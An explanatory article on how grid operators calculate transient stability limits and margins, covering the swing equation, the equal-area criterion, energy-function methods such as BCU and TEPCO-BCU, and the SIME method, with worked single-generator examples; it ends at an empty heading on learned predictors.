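# How grid operators use stability margins and simulation in real-time decisions

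## What a stability limit is and how it is calculated

Grid operators work in control rooms, where they watch the flows on transmission lines and decide how much each power plant produces. Part of their job is to keep the grid out of states in which a single fault would bring it down. A fault can do this by causing a loss of transient stability, the ability of a grid's generators to stay in step with one another after a large disturbance such as a short circuit. The loss can take less than a second, so operators work to limits that engineers calculate in advance. A stability limit is the highest flow or output at which studies find that the grid survives a given list of faults. The official North American definition, which ps-wiki's *Stability Limit* (2025) reproduces, refers to the maximum flow "through some particular point in the system". On a large grid, that point is often an interface,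 a group of lines with a single limit on their combined flow.

### Why generators must stay in step

Steam, gas and hydro plants make electricity with synchronous generators, whose rotors turn in lockstep with the grid's alternating voltage. Some rotors run at a slightly more advanced angle than others, and the further a rotor leads the grid, the more power it sends out, up to a maximum at 90 degrees. In steady running the turbine's push balances the electrical pull and the angles between machines stay constant. Van Cutsem (2019), in *Transient stability analysis and improvement*, a lecture course from Liège, uses that constancy as the definition of synchronism. (Wind, solar and battery plants mostly connect through power electronics and have their own kinds of instability.)

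A short circuit near a power plant usually speeds the generator up, even though it draws a heavy current. The voltage near the fault collapses, so the network can carry little power away from the generator. The turbine keeps driving the rotor because valves can't shut off the steam or water in a tenth of a second, and the excess power accelerates the rotor. Protective relays detect the fault and circuit breakers disconnect it, typically within five cycles of the alternating current, or 0.1 seconds on a 50 Hz grid. By then the rotor is ahead of its normal position relative to the grid and still moving further ahead. If it gets too far ahead, the grid's pull on it weakens and the generator falls out of step with the others. Its own protection then disconnects it to prevent damage, while the wide swings in angle lower the voltage for customers.

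An overstressed corridor can collapse in less than a second, according to *Online Stability Solutions* (Giri, Parashar and colleagues, 2013), a paper from the control-system vendor Alstom Grid. That is too fast for an operator to read the alarm and decide what to do. The paper describes relays that act in under 200 milliseconds and control-room software that works over minutes to hours, with a poorly covered gap between the two.

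Operators can therefore change the operating point beforehand or arm equipment that acts automatically. They change the operating point mainly by having a plant produce less or by raising its excitation (the current that magnetises the rotor), which strengthens its tie to the grid. The automatic equipment includes valves that cut the steam to a turbine within about half a second, schemes that disconnect one generator of a plant to save the rest, and braking resistors that absorb power during the fault. *Stability of Power Systems* (Ghandhari, 2021), written for students at Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology, gives an example in which switching in a braking resistor extends the longest survivable fault from 0.146 to 0.237 seconds.

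Whether a grid is transiently stable depends on both its operating point and the disturbance. A grid may be stable against one fault and unstable against another, and Van Cutsem observes that it can keep operating as long as the destabilizing fault doesn't happen. Its voltages and flows may look normal to an operator, so the industry has to decide in advance which faults to plan for. A specified fault or loss of equipment that the grid is supposed to survive is called a contingency. The basic rule for choosing contingencies is N-1, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major element at any time. After a loss, operators must return the grid to a state in which it could survive another, normally within 15 to 20 minutes, according to Ghandhari.

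Operators choose which multiple losses to include by judging how likely they are. SONI's *Operating Security Standards* (2026), the rules for Northern Ireland's grid, recognise "exceptional" contingencies with a common cause, such as the loss of two circuits on the same tower. These go on the list when location, weather or temporary conditions make them more likely. SONI does not protect against the loss of two or more independent elements because it considers the probability too low. California ISO's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* (2025) likewise adds some multiple losses only while a visible condition, such as a brush fire or a breaker with a low-gas alarm, makes them credible. Every stability limit is checked only against the faults on such a list and may not hold for others.

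### The swing equation and the equal-area criterion

The physics of a single generator fits on one line. It is Newton's law for a rotor, and power engineers call it the swing equation:

M · d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe

Here δ is the rotor's angle relative to the grid, Pm the mechanical power coming in from the turbine, Pe the electrical power going out, and M the rotor's inertia. When more power comes in than goes out, the rotor accelerates. For one generator tied to a grid so large that its voltage and frequency don't budge, and ignoring losses, the outgoing power is

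Pe = Pmax · sin δ

where Pmax is the most the connection can carry.

Suppose a generator has Pm = 0.9 and Pmax = 1.8. Both are in "per unit", meaning multiples of a base power, so with a base of 1,000 megawatts the plant is producing 900. Its inertia constant H is 5 seconds, which means the spinning rotor stores as much energy as five seconds of output at base power. On a 60 Hz grid, M = 2H/(2π × 60) = 0.0265. A short circuit right beside the plant cuts Pe to zero, and once the fault clears, the connection is as strong as before. Van Cutsem calls this kind of self-clearing fault fictitious but useful for quick tests. In practice, breakers usually end a fault by opening the faulted line, which leaves a weaker connection.

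Before the fault, power in equals power out, so sin δ = 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. Two angles satisfy this equation, 30 and 150 degrees, and the generator operates at 30 degrees. If the rotor moves slightly forward from there, the grid pulls it back harder than the turbine pushes it forward, and it returns. Past 150 degrees, the grid's pull is weaker than the turbine's push, so the rotor keeps moving forward and does not come back.

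During the fault the generator delivers no power to the grid, so its rotor accelerates at the constant rate Pm/M. After t seconds it has gained an angle of Pm · t²/2M. The equal-area criterion gives the largest angle at which the breakers can clear the fault and keep the generator in step, without solving for the motion that follows. Multiplying the swing equation by the rotor's speed relative to the grid and integrating shows that, on a plot of power against angle, the energy the rotor gains equals the area between Pm and Pe where Pm is larger. The energy the grid can absorb equals the area between them where Pe is larger, from the clearing angle up to 150 degrees. The generator stays in step if the first area is smaller than the second.

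Setting the two equal gives the critical clearing angle δc (in radians, 30 degrees is 0.524 and 150 degrees is 2.618):

cos δc = (0.9/1.8) × (2.618 − 0.524) + cos 150° = 1.047 − 0.866 = 0.181

So δc is 79.6 degrees, or 1.389 radians, and the time the rotor takes to get there is

t = √(2M(δc − 0.524)/Pm) = √(2 × 0.0265 × 0.865/0.9) ≈ 0.226 seconds

This is the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last before the generator loses synchronism. It is more than 13 cycles, while protection typically needs five to clear a fault.

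Much of that margin comes from assuming that the whole connection returns after the fault. Ghandhari describes a comparable case, with a slightly lighter rotor on a 50 Hz grid and an output of 1.0, in which the breakers open one of two parallel lines and it stays out. The maximum transfer falls from 1.79 to 1.26, and the critical clearing time is 0.107 seconds, barely longer than the 0.1 seconds of a typical five-cycle clearing. If the line had returned, the same calculation would give about 0.19 seconds.

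### The same fault as an energy sum

Since the areas are energies, lecture notes from Texas A&M University (2025) describe the equal-area criterion as a simplified "energy method". The fuller version works like a ball in a bowl. The fault throws the ball up the side, and whether it escapes depends on whether it has enough energy to clear the rim. An energy function is a formula that gives each state of the disturbed grid an energy, for comparison with the energy at which the generators lose synchronism. For the single generator it is

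V = ½Mω² − Pm(δ − δ₀) − Pmax(cos δ − cos δ₀)

where ω is the rotor's speed relative to the grid and δ₀ is the resting angle of 30 degrees. The first term is kinetic energy and the other two are potential energy. The rim of the bowl is the state in which the rotor just comes to rest at 150 degrees, and its energy is −0.9 × 2.094 + 1.8 × 1.732 ≈ 1.233. That is the critical energy.

Now let the breakers clear the fault after 0.15 seconds. The rotor has moved from 30 to about 52 degrees and is turning 1.35 percent too fast. Its kinetic energy is 0.344 and its potential energy 0.104, which makes 0.447 in all. The generator stays in step, with 0.785 to spare. This difference is the energy margin, the critical energy minus the grid's energy when the fault is cleared, and it comes to 64 percent of the critical energy. Getting there took no calculation of anything that happens after the breakers open.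 (A simulation would show the rotor swinging out to 79 degrees and then back.)

The energy function is exact for one machine with no losses. Van Cutsem notes that the equal-area criterion strictly applies to no more than two machines, and energy functions for the many machines on a real grid are approximations that need separate testing.

### From a verdict to a limit

The main alternative is time-domain simulation, which numerically solves the grid's equations of motion step by step after a contingency. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Energy Functions and Numerical Integration*, say it is the most commonly used method in practice because it is general and accurate. It can include voltage regulators, turbine controls and losses that would invalidate an energy function. Its drawback is that each run produces only one trajectory, in which the generators either stay synchronized or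 lose synchronism.

Ghandhari simulated the two-line case with a fault lasting 107.48 milliseconds, after which the system stayed stable, and again with a fault lasting 107.5 milliseconds, after which it did not. An engineer who saw only the first run might have guessed from the size of the swing that the boundary was near, but the run doesn't show how near. Finding the distance takes repeated runs on both sides of the boundary. Wu and colleagues did this for a standard nine-bus test grid (a bus is a node of the network) and found that its critical clearing time was between 0.25 and 0.26 seconds.

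A critical clearing time is of limited use to an operator, who can't make a breaker open faster but can have a plant produce less. In *On-Line Transient Stability Assessment Scoping Study*, a survey of early control-room tools, Vittal, Sauer and colleagues (2005) stressed that operators need limits on plant output or interface flow, as well as knowing whether a case is stable. To find such a limit, engineers fix the clearing time at what the protection system can achieve and raise the power until the simulated grid becomes unstable.

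In the example, the limit is found by raising the generator's output while keeping the clearing time at 0.15 seconds. Higher output makes the rotor accelerate faster during the fault and leaves less spare power transfer to the grid to slow it afterwards. The generator stays in step at 1.16 per unit but narrowly fails to at 1.17. The stability limit is about 1.168 per unit, or 1.17 rounded.

| Output (per unit) | Critical clearing time | Energy margin for a 0.15 s fault |
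|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.226 s | 64% |
| 1.00 | 0.195 s | 47% |
| 1.05 | 0.181 s | 36% |
| 1.168 | 0.150 s | 0% |

Mešter (2026), in *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability*, reports the same pattern for a published benchmark, a 500-megawatt machine at the end of a 200-kilometre line. The machine's critical clearing time drops from 205.6 milliseconds at 80 percent of rated loading to 180.4 milliseconds at 100 percent and 153.7 milliseconds at 120 percent.

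The table also shows how much the stability limit depends on the assumed clearing time. If the main protection failed and a backup took 0.226 seconds to clear the fault, this plant's limit would be 0.90 instead of 1.17. Rulebooks differ on whether to assume such a failure. For its 275-kilovolt network, SONI assumes clearing times that include the worst single failure in the main protection. *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, a standard enforced by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), assumes that protection works normally in the single contingencies that every grid must study, though operators may add harsher cases. The standard also forbids operators, when setting a stability limit, from counting on the last-resort schemes that automatically cut off customers at low frequency or low voltage.

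Giri and colleagues describe how software finds the "true limit" and the operator then subtracts a safety margin, because the model and the measurements behind the limit are not fully accurate. *Transient Stability Considerations in System Operation* (2014) gives 10 percent as an example, which would lower the limit here from 1.17 to about 1.05. The table shows that at 1.05 the generator survives a fault of 0.181 seconds, so the breakers could open nearly two cycles late. It would also survive if the breakers opened on time and the connection were about 13 percent weaker than modeled, but not if both problems occurred together.

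A ten percent margin is a convention, as NERC requires those who set stability limits to state any margin they apply but prescribes no figure. Some operators derive the margin statistically. In Australia, AEMO's *Confidence Levels, Offsets & Operating Margins* (2010) does this by fitting an equation to many simulated cases.

### Three quantities called "margin"

Engineers use the word "margin" for several different things. In the example, with the plant producing 0.90:

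- The energy margin is 64 percent. It belongs to one fault, one clearing time and one operating point, and it is a property of the model.
- The operating margin is about 0.12 per unit, the buffer between the stability limit of 1.17 and the operating limit of 1.05. Somebody chose it.
- The headroom is 0.15 per unit, the distance from the present output to the operating limit.

If the operator raises the plant to 1.00, the headroom shrinks to 0.05 and the energy margin to 47 percent, while the operating margin does not change. At 1.05 the plant has "no margin left" only in the sense that its headroom is zero. The full operating margin still separates it from the calculated boundary, and the model predicts that the generator would survive the fault with an energy margin of 36 percent.

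Percentages can also be confusing because several different figures can be correct for the same generator at the same moment. Ghandhari defines three measures of how stable a case is, based on clearing time, energy and the two areas of the equal-area criterion. For the plant at 0.90 with a 0.15-second fault, they come to 34, 64 and 70 percent. Measured in power, the same plant is 23 percent below its stability limit.

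Mešter argues that operators also need a margin measured in time when loading is drifting upward, which none of these quantities provides. The proposed margin is the number of seconds left before breakers could no longer clear a given fault in time to preserve stability. In a single-machine demonstration, it gives 33 seconds of warning for a slow drift and 6 for a fast one. The idea is attractive, but its accuracy depends on a guess about how fast the drift will continue. For grids with many machines, Mešter offers an estimate without proof, though on a standard 39-bus test it came within 6 percent of the simulated clearing times.

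### From measurements to redispatch

In a control room, the calculation covers a network with thousands of nodes instead of one generator. It runs through a chain of programs, and errors can enter at every step. Sensors in substations first report voltages, flows and the positions of breakers. Their readings are slightly off, and some arrive late by an unknown amount. Newer instruments, called phasor measurement units, take 25 to 60 time-stamped readings a second, which Giri and colleagues put at up to 240 times the older rate. These give operators a much clearer view of the grid's present state. But *Hybrid Simulation/Measurement-Based Framework for Online Dynamic Security Assessment* (Del Rosso, Farantatos and colleagues, 2014) points out that they can't show what a fault would do, so operators still need simulation for that.

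The simulation starts from the output of a state estimator, software that turns imperfect measurements into one consistent picture of the grid's present state. To simulate a fault, engineers also need the inertia of each generator, the settings of its controls and the behaviour of the loads, which come from a database. The database can be badly wrong. Giri and colleagues compared recordings of a real disturbance with a simulated reconstruction. In the recordings, a 1.07 Hz oscillation died away, with a damping of 5.59 percent. In the simulation, the same oscillation had a damping of −0.73 percent, which means it grew. That model made the grid look less stable than it was, but an error in damping can just as easily make it look more stable.

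Simulations can also be inaccurate because they leave out how neighbouring grids behave, even though the generators there swing too. Vittal and colleagues noted in 2005 that control-room models mostly represented these grids as steady flows across the border. In 2014, Del Rosso and colleagues still listed the lack of neighbouring grids in the models as an obstacle to accurate simulation.

Dynamic security assessment (DSA) software then repeatedly tests the present state against the contingency list. It can miss a dangerous fault because nobody listed it or, less visibly, because a filter discarded it. When the list is long, a quick filter first removes the contingencies that look harmless, and it can wrongly remove a dangerous one before it is simulated.

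Simulation speed used to be the main obstacle to calculating stability limits in real time. In 2014, Del Rosso and colleagues estimated that operators needed hundreds of simulations every 5 to 15 minutes, but a limited number of them took 20 to 30 minutes. They also reported that 500 processor cores running in parallel could simulate 4,096 contingencies on a 20,502-bus model in under 400 seconds. In 2026, Mešter described analysing hundreds of contingencies every few minutes as existing control-room practice, though the usual output was a green or red indicator of transient stability. Even a fast result describes the grid as it was some minutes earlier.

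To turn pass-or-fail results into a limit, engineers raise the flow in the model until the system fails the test for one of the contingencies, and that first failure sets the limit. They raise the flow by having some plants produce more and others less, and the limit can change with the choice of plants. According to NERC's *Methods for Establishing IROLs* (2018), engineers still did most of this work in advance, but near-real-time updates were becoming more common. California ISO has its operators start from seasonal studies and repeat the assessment for planned outages, for the days ahead and finally in real time, because it expects the assumptions to improve as the hour approaches. A limit calculated in advance has had more scrutiny, but it depends on a forecast of which lines and plants will be in service.

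Operators then subtract the operating margin from the calculated limit. Giri and colleagues, who were selling the software, argue that better measurements and models justify a smaller margin, which would free up capacity on existing lines. But a more accurate model removes only the part of the margin that covers model error, so operators still need as much room as before for a breaker that opens late.

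Operators see a compact result, consisting of a flow, a limit and the headroom between them. Del Rosso and colleagues would give dispatchers the current conditions and trends, the limits to observe, and alarms with specific remedies, and would leave the detailed results to reliability engineers.

That headroom can vanish even if the flow doesn't change. Del Rosso and colleagues simulated a load centre in Connecticut that depended on three interface lines. Their case involves voltage collapse rather than loss of synchronism, but the sequence is the same. At first the total flow was under the N-1 limit. Then a line inside the area tripped and the limit dropped below the existing flow, but the operator could learn this only after new simulations had finished. A second line tripped before the operator had corrected anything, and the voltage collapsed.

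The usual correction is redispatch, which changes how much each power plant produces in order to alter flows. Some plants change their output slowly, and none follows its instructions exactly. North American rules allow for the delay. NERC requires an assessment of the grid at least once every 30 minutes. For interconnection reliability operating limits, whose breach could lead to instability or cascading outages, the definition in ps-wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit* allows at most 30 minutes above the limit. NERC's 2018 guideline has operators use any available action to bring the flow back below the limit, up to and including cutting off customers before any fault has occurred. Until the flow is back below the limit, whether the grid would survive the listed fault depends on how much of the operating margin the errors along the chain have already used up.

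## Energy functions tested on a 12,000-bus grid model

Calculating a single generator's energy margin requires no simulation of what happens after the breakers open. If the same shortcut worked for a whole grid, operators could check hundreds of contingencies in the time that a few simulations take, and learn how close each one came to instability. Wu and colleagues, in *Beyond Energy Functions and Numerical Integration*, trace the idea to 1947, before power engineers had digital computers. The rim of the bowl is hard to find for a whole grid. For one generator it is an angle, 150 degrees in the earlier example, but for 1,300 generators it is a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, and some parts of it are much higher than others.

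### The boundary of the stable region

With several generators, the energy function has the same ingredients as before, added up over machines and pairs of machines. Mitra, Benidris and colleagues (2016), in *A Lyapunov Function Based Remedial Action Screening Tool Using Real-Time Data*, give the most common form. Without losses in the network it is

V = ½ Σ Mᵢωᵢ² − Σ Pᵢ(δᵢ − δᵢˢ) − Σ Cᵢⱼ(cos δᵢⱼ − cos δᵢⱼˢ)

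Angles and speeds are relative to the inertia-weighted average of all the machines. Pᵢ is the turbine power of machine i minus the load at its own terminals, δᵢⱼ is the angle between machines i and j, Cᵢⱼ is the most power their connection can carry, and the superscript s marks the resting angles.

Three generators have two independent angles between them, so their potential energy forms a landscape that one could draw on a map. The grid rests at the bottom of a basin. Around the basin runs a ridge with several passes. At the top of a pass, every generator's input matches its output, so the grid could in principle stay there, but the slightest push sends it back into the basin or down the far side. Engineers call such a state an unstable equilibrium point. The states from which the grid returns to rest make up its stability region, and the ridge corresponds to the region's boundary. (The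 full region includes the machines' speeds as well as their angles, so even for three machines it has four dimensions.)

*A BCU Method for Direct Analysis of Power System Transient Stability* (Chiang, Wu and Varaiya, 1994) starts from a theorem about this boundary. The theorem applies to any grid model that has an energy function in the paper's strict sense. Such a function must never increase as the grid moves, must not stay constant except at an equilibrium, and can stay bounded only if the grid's state does too. Because the function keeps falling as the grid moves, motion along the boundary can't loop and has to end at one of the unstable equilibrium points. The boundary therefore divides into pieces, each made up of the states that move toward the same unstable equilibrium point.

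Each pass has a different energy, and one of these energies must serve as the method's threshold. The lowest pass on the whole ridge is a safe choice, because a grid with less energy than that can't cross the ridge anywhere. But the lowest pass may belong to a generator hundreds of kilometres from the fault, and using it classifies many stable cases as unstable. Another option is the exit point, where the grid would cross the ridge if the fault were never cleared. *Approaching the Transient Stability Boundary of a Power System* (2021) explains that the potential energy boundary surface method takes its threshold from there. This threshold is quick to compute, but it can be too high because the ridge is higher at the exit point than at the pass below it. Chiang and colleagues warn that the method can err in both directions.

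They prefer the controlling unstable equilibrium point, which is the one the grid would approach if it started from the exit point. They prove that a grid heading for the part of the stability boundary that contains the exit point must reach the controlling point's energy level before it reaches the boundary. If the grid's energy is below that level when the breakers open, the grid is still inside the boundary. Any error then makes the grid look less stable than it is, provided that the energy function is exact and the engineer has found the right controlling point.

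### The BCU method, step by step

Earlier methods could not reliably find the right pass. One based its search on a guess about which machines would break away. In tests by Chiang and colleagues, it sometimes found no equilibrium and sometimes found the wrong one. Their own method, BCU ("boundary of stability region based controlling unstable equilibrium point"), searches in a simplified version of the grid called the reduced-state system, which keeps the generators' angles and drops their speeds. Each angle changes at a rate set by that machine's power imbalance, so the system has no momentum and stops where the imbalances are zero. The reduced system has half as many variables as the full one and the same equilibrium points.

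The calculation for one contingency runs as follows:

1. Simulate the fault as if nobody cleared it, and record the angles. Engineers call this path the fault-on trajectory.
2. Find the exit point, where the potential energy of the post-fault network first peaks along that path.
3. Start the reduced system at the exit point and let it slide along the ridge until the total power imbalance reaches its first minimum.
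4. From there, solve the equations for a state with no imbalance at all. With every speed set to zero, this is the controlling unstable equilibrium point, and its energy is the critical energy.
5. Calculate the grid's energy at the moment when the breakers really do clear the fault, and subtract it from the critical energy. The result is the energy margin.

The full model has to run only until the exit point, typically a fraction of a second of simulated time. A conventional study continues for several seconds after the fault, and simulating those seconds uses most of the computation.

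Chiang and colleagues tested the BCU method on a model with 50 generators and 145 buses and compared its critical clearing times with those from step-by-step simulation. In all but one case, BCU gave a slightly shorter time, so it erred on the safe side. The exception was a fault at bus 58, where BCU gave 0.59 seconds and simulation gave 0.51. A fault cleared there after 0.55 seconds would have passed the energy test but still broken up the grid. The error came from the energy function, although the search had found the right equilibrium. The function assumed that the machines' angles moved in a straight line during the fault, but in this case a whole group of machines swung away together and their angles did not follow a straight line.

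### 199 contingencies on 1,300 generators

*Transient Stability Evaluation of a 12,000-bus Power System Data Using TEPCO-BCU* (2005) reports a much larger test, in which Tada, Takazawa and colleagues applied their program to a model with 12,000 buses and 1,300 generators. The team came from Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Cornell University, the software firm Bigwood Systems and the American grid operator PJM. Several members had helped develop the method, so this was not an independent evaluation.

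TEPCO-BCU works in two stages. A series of filters based on BCU first picks out the contingencies that are clearly stable. The rest go to a simulation that uses the BCU results as a guide. The team set five requirements for the filters, and the first was that they catch every unstable contingency. The list had 199 contingencies, some with as many as 16 pieces of equipment out of service. For comparison, the team ran TEPCO's detailed simulation program on every one.

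TEPCO-BCU classified 184 contingencies as stable, and all of them were stable in the detailed simulation. It flagged the other 15 as unstable or possibly unstable, and 2 of those were actually unstable. The 13 false alarms are tolerable because each requires only one more simulation. Tada and colleagues point out that only 7.5 percent of the list would need detailed study. That figure leaves out the simulation TEPCO-BCU itself runs in its second stage, which 36 of the contingencies, or 18 percent, went through.

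The team also compared critical clearing times. They preferred these to energy margins as a measure of severity because each contingency leaves a different network, and energy margins are hard to compare across networks. In the detailed simulation, they searched for clearing times only up to 0.2 seconds. Every TEPCO-BCU time on their plot of the two results is conservative relative to the simulated one.

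The speed comparison is less clear. Tada and colleagues used a 2.7 GHz Pentium 4 and reported these times per contingency:

| Program | Contingencies | Average | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCU filters | 163 | 11.6 s | 0.01 s | 49.5 s |
| BCU-guided simulation | 36 | 49 s | 29 s | 68 s |
| Detailed simulation | 199 | 6,695 s | 866 s | 39,000 s |

The first two rows average about 18 seconds. But in the paper's text, the detailed simulation takes about 600 seconds per contingency, an eleventh of the figure in the table. The table may count all the repeated runs needed to find a critical clearing time, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. TEPCO-BCU was about 33 times faster than the detailed simulation by the text's figure and 365 times faster by the table's.

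Even at 18 seconds each, the 199 contingencies would take one processor about an hour. Tada and colleagues concluded that the program had to be faster before operators could use it on-line for a grid of this size. On a 3,000-bus model, the program took 4.6 seconds per contingency, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the grid.

### How much two unstable cases can show

The paper reports that the program caught 100 percent of the unstable contingencies, but there were only two. A program that catches 22 percent of unstable cases would catch two out of two about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05), so at 95 percent confidence the true catch rate could be as low as about 22 percent. To establish a rate of at least 95 percent with the same confidence, the program would have had to catch 59 unstable cases without a miss. If 2 in every 199 contingencies are unstable, the test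 would need a list of nearly 5,900 contingencies to include that many unstable ones.

The 184 correct "stable" verdicts look more impressive, but they don't help much. Statistically they are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.6 percent among such verdicts. Since only 1 percent of the contingencies were unstable to begin with, a program that passed every contingency without looking would have had an error rate below that. (These calculations treat the contingencies as independent, which faults on the same grid are not.)

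The clearing times are better evidence than the stable or unstable classifications, because comparing two numbers can reveal an overestimate of stability even when the contingency is stable. None of the comparisons showed one. If TEPCO-BCU generally overestimated stability, that should have shown up on the plot. A rare failure like the one at bus 58 might not have, especially with a single set of grid data.

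Tada and colleagues guarantee stability when the energy margin is positive, but only "with respect to the provided data and model". Their calculation involves three models. The detailed one has realistic exciters, which supply a generator's magnetising current, and power system stabilisers, which damp its swings. The simplified model replaces each exciter with a single gain and a single time constant, and each stabiliser with extra damping. The third is the reduced-state system, which BCU searches. There is a mathematical link between the reduced system and the simplified model under certain conditions. Nobody has proved the link between the simplified model and the detailed one, and the team relied on numerical comparisons.

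The simplification is usually pessimistic, because a simple exciter supports the generator less than a real one. On a 3,000-bus model of TEPCO's own grid, leaving out the stabilisers made the results too pessimistic to be useful, so the team added the equivalent damping. However, the paper also reports a few cases in which the energy margin may have been too optimistic. These involved faults near generators with fast, thyristor-based voltage regulators, whose benefit the simplified model overstated, and the team was still looking for a remedy. The paper therefore includes an exception to the safe-side rule, although none occurred among the 199 contingencies.

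### Losses and the search for the right pass

The energy function above leaves out losses. Real lines have resistance, and many models also fold customers' loads into the network between the generators, where they act like losses. This adds a term to the potential energy:

Iᵢⱼ = ∫ Dᵢⱼ cos δᵢⱼ d(δᵢ + δⱼ)

Dᵢⱼ measures the loss between machines i and j. The integral's value depends on the path the angles take, and only a simulation can supply that path, so the shortcut no longer avoids simulation. The usual workaround is to assume a straight-line path, the assumption that failed at bus 58. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that no general, exact energy function exists for grids with such losses.

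The journal printed their paper with comments from other engineers, several of whom raised this problem. P. G. Murthy and Mania Pavella of the University of Liège doubted that the search would always find the right equilibrium once losses were included. Chiang and colleagues answered that all their test cases had included losses and that the theory still held when the losses were small enough. Their proof shows that such a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, so an engineer can't check whether a particular grid meets the condition.

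Vijay Vittal and A. A. Fouad of Iowa State University had tried BCU on nearly sixty cases, using four systems with 50 to 161 generators, most of them heavily stressed. They needed five modifications to make it work. In theory the third step should end close to the controlling point, but in one case it put the first generator at 34 degrees, while the equilibrium they eventually found had it at 90. They still thought the third step's result was a very good starting point for a sufficiently robust solver.

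That solver is a weak spot. Mitra and colleagues explain that the set of starting points from which it reaches the right answer can be fractal, so a small error in the exit point may send it to a different equilibrium or to none. *A New Method for Transient Stability Assessment Based on Critical Trajectory* (Yorino, Kamei and Zoka, 2005) reports tests of a refined version of BCU on 15 faults in two small test grids. The method found no equilibrium for three of the faults. An engineer can see this kind of failure and simulate the case instead, but if the solver settles on the wrong equilibrium, it produces a false margin that looks normal.

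BCU's theory also rests on an assumption that other researchers disputed in papers from 1995 and 1999, which Yorino and colleagues list. The assumption concerns transversality, which roughly means that the surfaces of motion leading into and out of the equilibrium points cross cleanly instead of just touching. Almost any single grid model has this property. But Chiang and colleagues extend the result from the reduced system to the full one by gradually deforming one into the other, which requires clean crossings at every stage, and the property can still fail at some stage. If it does, an equilibrium point on the reduced system's stability boundary may not be on the full system's boundary. The assumption is difficult to check for a large grid, so in practice the case for BCU depends on tests like TEPCO's.

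Mešter's 2026 paper suggests that the most important of these problems is certifying the controlling equilibrium point. Mešter finds that no one can yet do this for a grid with many machines, although one can put tight bounds on the work done by losses while the fault lasts. Ignoring the losses makes the margins too optimistic.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Calculating Domain of Attraction Boundary of Power Systems* that the 1988 proof behind the picture of ridges and passes contained a flawed lemma. Michael Fisher and colleagues found the flaw and preserved the conclusion by strengthening the assumptions. But the corrected theorem allows for closed loops on the boundary as well as equilibrium points, and the 2026 paper computes an example with three machines. On that part of the ridge, a reduced system like the one BCU uses would circle forever instead of reaching a pass.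 A grid model with such a loop can't have an energy function in Chiang's strict sense. The paper's new algorithms trace the exact boundary, including any loops, but so far only for two and three machines.

### Converters with negative damping

All of this concerns synchronous generators, but most wind and solar plants connect through grid-following converters, which use a control called a phase-locked loop to track the angle of the grid's voltage. The equations for such a converter resemble the swing equation, but *Transient Stability Analysis for Grid Following Converters in Low-Inertia Power Systems* (Sun, Diao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the converter's damping varies with the cosine of the angle. Beyond about 90 degrees, the damping becomes negative and amplifies the swing. Energy can then increase during the swing, which an energy function must never do. The usual formula can therefore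 overestimate the critical clearing time, and the converter may lose synchronism on its second swing after surviving the first.

Counting only states with positive damping as safe avoids the problem but excludes much of the stable region. Sun and colleagues instead use Zubov's method, which starts from an equation for how fast the function has to fall and builds the function to match, as a series of polynomials. Their simulations confirm that it works for one converter connected to one synchronous machine, a model with three variables. The method would be much harder to apply to a large grid, because the sixth-degree polynomial in such a series has 28 coefficients for three variables and about 1.6 billion for a hundred.

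### Reading a margin from a simulation

Engineers in Liège instead kept the simulation and extracted a margin from it. *On-line Transient Stability Constrained ATC Calculations*, by Avila Rosales, Ruiz-Vega and colleagues, described their method, SIME ("single machine equivalent"), in 2000. An ordinary simulation program calculates the motion of every generator. At each step, SIME divides the generators into those pulling ahead and the rest, replaces the two groups with one equivalent machine connected to a very large grid, and applies the equal-area criterion to that machine. The extended equal-area criterion, which Murthy and Pavella had recommended over BCU in their printed comment, uses the same reduction. SIME generalises it by updating the equivalent machine throughout the simulation. SIME can handle losses and exciters because the simulation already includes them.

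The simulation can stop as soon as the equivalent machine passes the angle at which the grid's pull no longer exceeds the turbine's push. If the machine is still moving forward then, with speed ω, the case is unstable and the margin is −½Mω², the negative of the kinetic energy that the grid did not absorb. In the earlier single-generator example, with an output of 0.90 and a fault lasting 0.25 seconds, slightly more than the critical clearing time, the rotor reaches 150 degrees with a kinetic energy of 0.35. The margin is −0.35, exactly what the energy function gives.

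Avila Rosales and colleagues used SIME to filter 36 contingencies on a standard test system. The first stage discarded 25. Of the remaining 11, the second stage found 4 harmful, 3 potentially harmful and 4 harmless.

A margin is also useful for redispatch, because software can calculate how it responds to the output of each plant. For one of the harmful contingencies, SIME identified 39 generators that were pulling ahead, with a combined output of 27,714 megawatts. The software moved 808 megawatts of this to other generators and needed only one trial to find an output at which the grid survived the fault. Tada and colleagues similarly used energy margins on a small test system with four generators. They added a minimum margin of 0.2 to the usual search for the cheapest dispatch, and the program found an acceptable solution on its third attempt. Fuel cost rose with the margin. With a pass-or-fail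 simulation, the operator has to guess which plants to move and then simulate again.

SIME's accuracy depends on how well one machine represents hundreds. In Mešter's 39-bus test, which used a similar reduction, all the errors were conservative. SIME is also much slower than a pure energy method because it has to run at least the beginning of a full simulation for every contingency.

### A prototype for Southern California Edison

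From 2012 to 2016, the US Department of Energy funded an attempt to make the energy approach fast enough for real-time use. Mitra and colleagues at Michigan State University led the project, and the utility Southern California Edison helped build the grid model. The project's tool is named after Lyapunov functions, which decrease along every path and so prove stability. It used the standard energy function, with the straight-line approximation for losses.

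What was new was the search for the controlling equilibrium point. The team used a homotopy method, which replaces the hard problem F(x) = 0 with a family of problems

t · F(x) + (1 − t) · G(x) = 0

where G has a known solution. The solver starts there, at t = 0, and follows the solution as t increases to 1. The method is slow but much less sensitive to its starting point, so the team could begin from a rough exit point and save the time that BCU spends on locating it precisely. The solver can still run into trouble at a turning point on the path. And when there are several equilibrium points, someone has to confirm that it has reached the controlling one.

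For the demonstration, a simulator at Florida State University imitated the utility's grid and sent its measurements over the internet to Michigan. The tool there screened the contingencies, chose remedies such as redispatch or disconnecting a generator, and sent the commands back. Mitra and colleagues described the result as a prototype vetted by utility staff and potentially ready for wider testing. They did not publish the results for the Southern California Edison system, because US rules restrict information about critical infrastructure. Their report uses the public 39-bus grid instead, so outsiders can't tell how well the search worked on the larger network.

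### Learned predictors

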